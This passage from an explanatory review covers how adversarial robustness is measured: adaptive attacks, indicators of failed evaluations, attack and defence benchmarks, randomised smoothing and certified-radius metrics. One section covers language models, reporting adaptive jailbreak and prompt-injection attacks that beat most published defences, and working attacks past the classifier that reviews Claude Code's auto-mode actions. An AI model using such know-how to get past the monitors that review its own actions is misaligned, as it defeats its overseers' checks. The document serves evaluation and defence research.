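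In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) measured how much a fixed attack can overestimate robustness. AutoAttack's two APGD attacks each left 12% accuracy on a defence that transforms images at random, while an attack that averaged over the randomness reduced accuracy to 0%. For a defence based on JPEG compression, which has no usable gradient, they had to build the APGD perturbations on an undefended model and transfer them. Accuracy stayed at 51% under one attack and 70% under the other, but an attack fitted to the defence reduced it to about 1%.

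*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports an attack on another defence, which distorts the scores a black-box attacker sees without changing the predicted label. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% once the attacker allowed for the distortion. Fu and colleagues propose a replacement, but the evidence that it resists adaptive attacks comes from its designers' own analysis and tests, as it did for the defence they broke. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no existing defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

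### Checking whether the attack was strong enough

Some signs of a weak attack are visible in ordinary test results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random guessing finds errors that a gradient-based attack missed.
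- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

The camera with the rounded score shows the last three signs. Random guessing beats the gradient attack, which stays at 53 whether the budget is 5 or 50, even though any dark enough picture would count as a success.

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues include a checklist of checks like these for people who test defences, such as trying an unlimited budget and plotting accuracy against the size of the perturbation. But Pintor and colleagues write that most researchers neglected the checklist because it was hard to apply.

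AutoAttack now automates some of these checks. It warns users when it detects randomness or zero gradients, in addition to the comparison with Square described earlier. That comparison can miss a flawed test because Square, a black-box attack, may also fail to find existing errors.

Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic indicators, which look at how the attack behaved while it was running:

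| Indicator | When it is triggered | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | Use a smooth approximation of the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes move the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Silent success | The attack finds an error but returns a later picture that doesn't fool the model | Keep the best picture found |
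| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving noticeably over the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The picture fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The silent success problem affected the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries, so it may have inflated many published scores.

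Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences whose original tests were flawed, using 100 pictures for each. Every original test triggered at least one indicator. Once the tests were fixed, accuracies that had ranged from 32% to 95% fell to between 0% and 9%. Sound tests of an undefended model and an adversarially trained one triggered none of the indicators.

They then ran the two APGD attacks on another six robust models, mostly from RobustBench. For every model, the attacks failed on some pictures even with an unlimited budget, so Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. These failures are a good reason to try a better attack, but they don't show how much lower the true scores are.

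### Planting errors for the attack to find

A tester can also check an attack by giving it a problem known to have a solution. For example, the original camera labels a scene with a brightness of 80 "day" anywhere within the budget of 5. The tester keeps the rounding but moves the dividing line from 50 to 77, so errors now exist between 75 and 77. PGD still doesn't move, so its failure on the original camera was no evidence of robustness.

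Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for neural networks. For each test picture, they generate random variations, some well inside the perturbation budget and others at its limit. They keep all of the defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Every variation at the limit is then an adversarial example for the new network. They run the original attack on this network, and the attack passes if it finds an error at least 95% of the time. They also try random guessing, because a test that guesswork can pass is too easy.

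The attacks used in the original papers failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Two of those 11 defences had never been broken. For one of them, the original attack found the planted errors for only 4% of pictures, which led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing the bug and running the attack for 75 steps instead of 20 reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence included a detector that the original attack had ignored, and an attack that accounted for it cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

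The test also passed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the improved attacks failed the test despite breaking the defences they targeted, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. Passing is therefore necessary for a good evaluation, but not sufficient. The test needs changes for networks with an unusual last layer, but a deployer can reasonably ask a supplier for results from such a test.

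### Can AI agents do adaptive testing?

Adaptive testing takes expert time, which is one reason it is often done badly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can do it instead. It includes 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions within a fixed budget.

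Collecting the real defences showed how hard it can be to check published claims. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers and identified 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code, but they could get the code working for only 46.

One paper on agents that attack defences recommends showing the robust accuracy of every defence, sorted from lowest to highest. If a shorter summary is essential, it suggests two numbers: the average robust accuracy across all the defences, and the number of defences whose accuracy the agent cut to less than half its clean level. The average is 85.8% when an agent returns the images unchanged. An agent could lower the average by weakening many defences slightly, without increasing the number cut to less than half.

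The best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It broke 11 of the 51 and left an average robust accuracy of 63.5%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke fewer of the real defences but more of the 24 course exercises, 18 compared with 13. Much of the difficulty came from old or messy code. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the real defences running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and the full attack worked on 11. The agent never found a fix when the gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, which is the step where gradient masking matters most.

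These results are from early 2025 and both models are long out of date, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### The same mistake with language models

Tests of language model defences have often relied on fixed lists of known attacks, or on weak automated searches that were not designed for the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with stronger, adaptive attacks. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. The original figures were a poor basis for choosing between the defences because they reflected how weak the tests were.

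### What a result of zero can show

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would default to "auto mode" for most subscribers. In this mode a classifier reviews the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites a prompt injection success rate of 0.00% for the model Claude Opus 5 in auto mode.

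*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test that produced the figure, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and kept the scenarios hidden from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models in auto mode.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

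(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 3/720, or about 0.4%. Kaur's limit of 0.57% for 520 prompts comes from the same calculation.

But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because an attack that fails once will probably fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, repeating a scenario adds no information, so the test contains only 72 independent results and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

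Between these extremes, a standard approximation for the effective number of attempts is 720/(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 131 attempts and a limit of 2.3%. Every run ended the same way, so nobody can estimate ρ from these results, and 4% is the safer figure. A 4% limit would allow about 40 successes in a thousand similar attacks, instead of four.

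Both limits also depend on the 72 scenarios being a random sample of the attacks that matter. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to the models in the test or to auto mode. The attacks still succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on. But against the Claude models without auto mode, their average success rate was only 0.09%. That left auto mode with almost nothing to block, so the zero is weak evidence about how much protection it adds.

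In another test in the same announcement, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo had designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. A deployer worried about determined attackers may find them more informative than the earlier result of zero.

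On August 26, less than three weeks after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published working attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports that they succeeded in three of five runs, three of five and four of five. With samples this small, three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Willison (2026) first described the work as a prompt injection attack, but later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic one, because the model never followed malicious instructions from a website. The 72 scenarios may therefore not have tested this kind of attack, in which case their result of no successes in 720 attempts is consistent with Rehberger's frequent successes.

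## Does the ranking change with the size and kind of perturbation?

RobustBench ranks defences at a single perturbation budget in each of its attack tracks. Suppose defence A classifies 70% of pictures correctly at a budget of ε and 20% at 2ε, while defence B classifies 65% and 35% correctly. A leaderboard set at ε would put A ahead by 5 percentage points, and one set at 2ε would put B ahead by 15. If both accuracies fall linearly between the two budgets, B overtakes A at 1.25ε.

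A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the size of the budget, so it shows both results. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed it as a replacement for scores at a single budget. The curve starts at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and can never rise, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does.

### Crossings in trained models

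Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found crossings like this among small CIFAR-10 networks. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their l∞ results were:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
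| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. These networks had only four layers and were far weaker than the models on RobustBench, so the table doesn't show how often leading models change rank.

There is no general limit on how many times two classifiers can swap rank as the perturbation budget grows. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate lists of budgets, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three leading conferences reported results for only one budget.

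The data limit how large a budget can sensibly be. In a set of German traffic sign pictures, Risse and colleagues found two pictures from different classes only 0.07 apart under l∞, or about 18/255. A picture halfway between them is about 9/255 from each, so at that budget no classifier can be right on every permitted version of both. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.27 apart, so the limit there is about 34/255. A budget chosen for CIFAR-10 may therefore be too large for road signs.

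### Minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so plotting robust accuracy against budget requires a separate run for each point. A minimum-norm attack, such as AutoAttack's FAB component, looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each picture. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of pictures that need a larger change.

Suppose the smallest changes that make a model misclassify five pictures are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 22, in steps of 1/255. The model already gets the first picture wrong without any change, so its clean accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 4 steps, it still gets three pictures right (60%), and at 8 steps it gets two right (40%).

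The area under this curve is the average of the five distances, (0 + 3 + 6 + 9 + 22)/5 = 8 steps. The area equals the average distance for any robustness curve that continues until accuracy reaches zero, which makes the scores below easier to interpret. As with any score based on attacks, the distances and the curve are only upper bounds.

### AttackBench: how close is an attack to the best known?

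In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They allowed each attack 2,000 queries per picture, counting each forward pass (which computes the model's output) and each backward pass (which computes a gradient) as a query. For every picture, they kept the smallest successful change any attack found. The sizes of these changes give a lower envelope, the lowest curve the attacks can produce together.

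They then scored each attack by how close its own curve came to the envelope. Later work calls the score the attack optimality index (AOI):

AOI = (c × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c × ε₀ − area under the envelope)

Here c is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the envelope reaches zero. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of c × ε₀ and an AOI of 0, while an attack that matches the envelope has an AOI of 1.

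If the five distances above are the best known, c × ε₀ is 0.8 × 22 = 17.6 and the area under the envelope is 8. Suppose an attack finds the best change for every picture except the fourth, where it needs 15 steps instead of 9. The area under its curve is 9.2, so its AOI is (17.6 − 9.2)/(17.6 − 8) = 0.875.

The best l∞ attack on CIFAR-10, a targeted version of APGD, had an average AOI of 97.6%. No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several.

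Different code for the same attack could give very different results. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in a public library called ART scored about 26% because its default of five random starts instead of one used up the queries too soon. Under l∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% with its default cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 97% with the DLR loss as its default. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise auditing an attack's code before testing a model with it. Reporting that a model was tested with APGD is not enough without the version and settings.

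### Choosing attacks under a query budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use these ideas to rank defences. They call the lower envelope the attack frontier. Running every attack in full on every new model would take too much computation, so they look for an ensemble that gets close to the frontier within a fixed number of queries.

Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, which they also run from random starting points and against chosen wrong classes. One is a new version of APGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after a success and expands it after a failure.

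The selection procedure starts with an empty ensemble. At each step, it selects the attack and the number of extra queries that raise the average AOI most per extra query. For example, if 200 more queries for one attack would raise the average AOI from 0.950 to 0.960, and 600 more for another would raise it to 0.968, the procedure selects the first, which gains 0.00005 per query instead of 0.00003. It stops when the query budget runs out or no increase would raise the average AOI.

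Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, under the l0, l1, l2 and l∞ norms, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used 17 of the models to build ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then checked the ensembles on the other 13. The average AOI on the other 13 was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the original 17.

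This table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 new models. A stronger attack leaves lower robust accuracy.

| Norm | Ensemble at least as strong over the whole curve | Ensemble at least as strong at AutoAttack's usual budget | Average robust accuracy at that budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 models | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
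| l∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack therefore remains slightly stronger at its own l∞ budget. It also used fewer queries, averaging at most about 7,000 per picture for any of these models, because it stops once it has broken a picture. The whole-curve comparison is less exact, since Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. The new ensemble offers little to a deployer who cares only about l∞ changes of up to 8/255. It is more useful to one who needs the whole curve, or results under l0, which AutoAttack's standard version doesn't cover.

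### How far the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by AutoAttack's results at each of ten budgets. Under l2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places as the budget varied. Under l∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

Some of these changes in ranking are inevitable because the ranking at a tiny budget is almost the same as the ranking by clean accuracy, which often differs from the ranking under attack. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of defences that changed places above the usual l∞ budget, so most of the l∞ changes happened below it. The standard l∞ ranking may therefore be a better guide to larger perturbations than the total number of changes suggests.

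### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues first construct a defence frontier. For each picture, they take the defence that forces the attacker to make the largest change, and use that distance. The frontier is the curve for an imaginary model that is as robust on every picture as the best defence in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

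DOI = area under the defence's curve / area under the defence frontier

Each area is an average distance, so the DOI is the average change needed to fool the defence divided by the average change needed to fool the imaginary model.

A defence with a higher DOI can do worse against small perturbations. Suppose the five distances used earlier (0, 3, 6, 9 and 22) belong to one defence, and a second defence has distances of 0, 9, 9, 9 and 9 on the same pictures. Taking the larger distance for each picture gives a frontier of 0, 9, 9, 9 and 22, with an average of 9.8. The first defence has an average of 8 and a DOI of 0.82, while the second has an average of 7.2 and a DOI of 0.73. But if attackers can change each value by at most 8 steps, the second defence withstands attacks on four of the five pictures and the first on only two. The first has a higher DOI because one picture needs a change of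 22 steps, which is far more than these attackers can make.

The ranking also changed with the budget for two real CIFAR-10 models. At the usual l2 budget of 0.5, the first model classified 70.3% of images correctly under the largest ensemble and the second 58.9%. But the second has the higher DOI, 60.4% against 59.5%, because it does better at larger budgets. The first is the better choice if attackers stay within 0.5.

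Even if the area is measured only up to a chosen budget, the ranking can depend on that budget, just as it depended on the choice of a single ε. Suppose defences A and B from the start of this section both have a clean accuracy of 90%, and accuracy changes linearly between the known points. Between zero and ε, A averages 80% and B averages 77.5%, so A ranks higher. Between zero and 2ε, A averages 62.5% and B averages 63.75%, so B ranks higher.

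The DOI also depends on which other defences are in the pool. A defence with an area of 0.60 has a DOI of 0.80 if the frontier's area is 0.75. If a stronger defence joins the pool and raises the frontier's area to 0.90, the DOI drops to 0.67, though the original defence is unchanged. The order of the existing defences stays the same, because all their areas are divided by the same number. Scionis and colleagues therefore publish a fixed pool for later comparisons. Reporting the area itself would be simpler for a supplier, because it is an average distance that doesn't change when new defences appear.

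A more serious problem is that every attack in the pool uses gradients. A defence like k-winners-take-all, which FAB couldn't break but Square could, might get a high DOI without being robust. It could also lower every other defence's DOI, because its inflated distances would raise the frontier. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are unreliable for defences that mask gradients, and suggest adding black-box attacks.

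### Rankings under different norms

Each defence has a separate DOI for each norm. This table gives the DOI, as a percentage, for five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, along with their ranks among all 20.

| Norms used in training | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 36.0 (13th) | 25.5 (14th) | 54.2 (16th) | 87.7 (1st) |
| l2 | 50.1 (5th) | 64.1 (2nd) | 82.0 (1st) | 54.5 (12th) |
| l1 | 63.4 (3rd) | 81.9 (1st) | 73.9 (3rd) | 43.3 (16th) |
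| l0 | 72.2 (1st) | 17.3 (18th) | 19.9 (18th) | 13.5 (18th) |
| l1, l2 and l∞ | 64.6 (2nd) | 60.0 (3rd) | 60.4 (7th) | 45.6 (15th) |

The best model under l∞ is in the bottom half under every other norm. Its score falls from 87.7 to 25.5 partly because the frontier is different, but its accuracy also falls, from 66.7% at the usual l∞ budget to 7.8% at an l1 budget of 12. That l1 budget is enough to switch twelve colour values from zero to full. The model trained against l1 attacks has 51.7% accuracy at the same budget.

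The ImageNet rankings agree more closely. The same three models, all from one research group, are in the top four under every norm.

Averaging the four indices would hide a failure like the one under l1. A stricter summary is union accuracy, the share of pictures the model still classifies correctly under attacks in every norm tested. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm (*S2O*, 2026), and it can be much lower because different attacks may break different pictures. On CIFAR-100, the model in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) has 28.40% accuracy under l1 but only 18.23% union accuracy across l1, l2 and l∞.

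Union accuracy requires a budget for each norm, so the problem of choosing a perturbation size recurs for each one. *S2O* reports union accuracy for two sets of budgets, one with an l∞ limit of 2/255 and the other with a limit of 8/255.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including some types that no norm describes. Their competitiveness ratio divides a defence's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy they could get from a model trained for that attack. Suppose a defence has 40% accuracy under one attack, where the best model has 50%, and 10% under another, where the best model has 40%. Its ratios are 80% and 25%, so its average is 52.5% and its worst case is 25%.

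Dai and colleagues found that defences had improved on average, but that all 16 did worse than random guessing in the worst case. An attacker who can choose the type of attack will look for the worst case, so the average is a poor guide to how well such an attacker would do.

### Adversarial hypervolume

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called the adversarial hypervolume, which also accounts for the model's confidence. For each picture and budget, they look for the change that most reduces the margin, which is the probability the model gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other. They count a negative margin as zero. The score is roughly the average margin over budgets from zero to a chosen maximum, a range they divide into ten steps.

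Suppose there are four steps instead of ten, and one model's margins on a picture are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, while another's are 0.3 at every step. The first model has a hypervolume of 0.4 and the second has 0.3, but only the first fails at the full budget.

Guo and colleagues saw a similar mismatch. When they removed synthetic images from a model's training data, its robust accuracy under l∞ fell from 54.7% to 40.8%, but its hypervolume rose from 0.46 to 0.56. They suggest that the model had become overconfident, and conclude that an evaluation needs both measures.

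A developer could even raise the hypervolume without changing any decisions, by scaling up the model's scores. In the earlier example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 give a margin of about 0.73, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to almost 1. The DOI doesn't have this flaw because it depends only on when the label changes.

The published hypervolumes also come from a fairly weak attack, a single version of APGD run for 20 iterations. It left an undefended ImageNet model with 27% accuracy at 4/255, where a strong attack would normally leave almost none. Hypervolume is a poor basis for choosing a defence, though it may help a developer see how a model's confidence declines.

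### Rejecting a candidate early

Scionis and colleagues describe a way to save computation when comparing a new defence with one already in use. The tester runs the 12,000-query ensemble on the existing defence but starts with 4,000 queries per picture on the candidate, using the same pictures and norm. More queries can lower the candidate's curve but never raise it. If the candidate's curve is already below the existing defence's at every perturbation budget, the tester can reject the candidate without running the remaining 8,000 queries per picture.

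In the example, the existing defence is the model that ranks first under l∞, and the candidate is the model trained on three norms. At 8/255, the existing defence keeps 66.7% after 12,000 queries, and the candidate keeps 36.0% after 4,000. The candidate fails because its curve is lower at the other budgets too.

A tester can use this rule to reject a candidate but not to approve one. If the curves cross, or the candidate's is higher, the tester has to continue to 8,000 or 12,000 queries. A deployer who knows which budgets matter may get an answer sooner by comparing the curves only at those budgets. The existing defence's curve is only an upper bound, so a better attack on that defence could still reverse the result.

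A rejection applies only to the norm tested. At the l1 budget of 12, the rejected candidate classifies 40.3% of pictures correctly and the existing defence 7.8%. If the likely attack is a large change to a few pixels, rejecting the candidate because of its l∞ result means losing the better defence.

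## Can a defence be scored without attacking it?

Every robust accuracy reported above comes from an attack, so a better attack could lower it. A certificate avoids this problem because it rests on a proof. Some researchers have proposed scores that estimate robustness from something easier to measure, such as how steeply the model's outputs change with its input. These scores need neither an attack nor a proof.

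### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into one with certifiable answers. Earlier researchers had proposed the method with weaker guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for normally distributed noise. The method has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
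2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original. On the scale from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.5 typically moves each colour value by more than a hundred steps out of 255. Because the noise is this heavy, developers train the original classifier on noisy pictures.

A small perturbation can't change the vote much, because the noisy copies of the altered picture look much like those of the unaltered one. If the winning label has probability p under the noise, it stays the winner for every perturbation with an l2 norm below

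R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the mean. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With a perturbation of size 1, an attacker could change a single colour value by 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues find the classifier whose winning label would lose votes fastest as the picture changes. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. A perturbation of size d lowers its winning label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), and no classifier does worse. The probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

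In the earlier camera example, the scene's brightness was 53 and the dividing line was at 50. With σ = 2, the noisy copies get the label "day" about 93.3% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5, so R is 3, which is exactly the distance to the dividing line. Rounding the camera's score doesn't change R, because smoothing uses only the labels. A defence therefore can't inflate its certificate by masking gradients.

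The formula treats all the other classes as a single class with probability 1 − p, so it certifies nothing when p is one half or less. The general form is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the second most likely class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this form can still certify an input when p is below one half. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.10, for example, the radius is about 0.29.

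### The cost of a certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate a lower limit on its probability at 99.9% confidence. If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower limit is about 0.989, and the radius in the example drops from 1.16 to about 1.145.

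Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test of 10,000 pictures could produce up to ten wrong certificates on average. Certifying one picture took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a 2018 graphics card.

Returning a label without a radius takes less computation. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make it abstain often by choosing a perturbation that nearly ties the vote, even one slightly smaller than the certified radius. A deployer needs a plan for abstentions, such as sending those pictures to a person.

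A certificate can also help with a picture that someone has already altered. If the alteration is smaller than the radius certified around the altered picture, the smoothed classifier would have given the original the same label.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy against perturbations of size up to r, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers reached certified accuracies of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

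The average certified radius (ACR) reduces the whole curve to one number. It is the average radius over the test set, counting every input the model gets wrong as zero. Suppose five pictures have radii of 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.9. Certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%, and the ACR is 3.8/5 = 0.76, with half of the 3.8 coming from the last picture.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using the average certified radius (ACR). It proves that a classifier that gives every input the same label can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noisy copies of each input. Noise never changes this classifier's answer, so only the number of copies limits its certified radius. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

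For example, a classifier that labels everything "cat" is right on 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. With σ = 1, its certified radius on those pictures is 3.8, so its ACR is 0.1 × 3.8 = 0.38. A second classifier correctly labels 60% of the noisy copies of each picture. It gets the whole test set right, but its certified radius is about 0.24 for each picture, so its ACR is also about 0.24, and it ranks below the useless first classifier.

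The ranking can also depend on how many noisy copies the tester uses. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, classifier that is right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
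| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier stays ahead for any larger number of copies.

The ACR also favours real models with a milder form of the constant classifier's fault. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy picture adds about as much to the total as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Developers can therefore raise the ACR more by increasing p on pictures the model already gets right than by fixing its mistakes.

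To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a model to exploit the ACR. They discarded the hard pictures partway through training, showed the model easy pictures more often, and searched for noise that would still fool it on those. The model had the highest ACR in their CIFAR-10 comparison. This table compares it with plain training on noisy pictures and with CAT-RS, the previous leader, all at σ = 0.5.

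| Training method | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Built to raise the ACR | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The model with the highest ACR gets the fewest unattacked pictures right. It does better at large radii, where Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. But a deployer who expects only very small perturbations would do better with plain noise training. Of ten papers that customised a model and claimed a new best result, seven based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

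Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. The first, for when everyone uses the same number of copies and the same confidence level, is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each radius. A low σ suits small radii but can't certify large ones. At σ = 0.25, the limit of 3.8σ is 0.95, so certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is zero.

If the number of copies varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated from about 100,000 copies per picture. One model is better than another if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its inputs have p above the threshold. If neither model is ahead at every threshold, this method does not rank them.

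### Certificates without random noise

Deterministic verification analyses the network's calculations, so its guarantees have no sampling error and the deployed model needs only one run per input. Cohen and colleagues divide these methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a harmful perturbation exists within the budget. By 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values.

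Conservative methods handle larger networks but may fail to certify an input that is robust. Many of them work through the network layer by layer, tracking the range each value could take. Suppose an input lies between 4 and 6, and a network makes two copies of it and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that records only the range of each copy gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors can build up over many layers. In 2019 none of these methods worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, and Sun and colleagues still describe randomised methods as scaling better.

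### Certified and measured robustness at the same budget

This table sets the best certified accuracies in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison beside the top RobustBench models. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Budget | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy under known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.5 | 59.3% (76.6%) | 84.97% (95.54%) |
| l∞, 8/255 | 23.1% (42.0%) | 73.71% (93.68%) |

The l∞ certificate is derived from an l2 certificate. Every change within this l∞ budget has an l2 size of at most 1.74, so a certificate at an l2 radius of 1.75 covers it. Methods designed for l∞ may certify more inputs. The comparison also leaves out smoothing methods that clean up the noisy copies with a pretrained image generator, so 59.3% may not be the best l2 result either.

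The gap of almost 26 points under l2 is between different models, so it does not measure the uncertainty about any one of them. Some of the gap arises because smoothed classifiers lose accuracy under heavy noise. The clean accuracies show this loss, as the certified model would make about 19 more mistakes than the RobustBench model in every hundred ordinary pictures.

### CLEVER

CLEVER estimates how far an attacker must move an input to change its label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a simple bound. If the model's score for the correct class is ahead by 2, and the lead can't shrink by more than 4 per unit of distance, the attacker must move at least 2/4 = 0.5. In general, for the correct class y and another class j, the distance is at least

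(z_y − z_j) / L

where z_y and z_j are the two scores and L is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of their difference anywhere near the input. The CLEVER score is the smallest such distance over all the other classes, up to the radius of the region searched.

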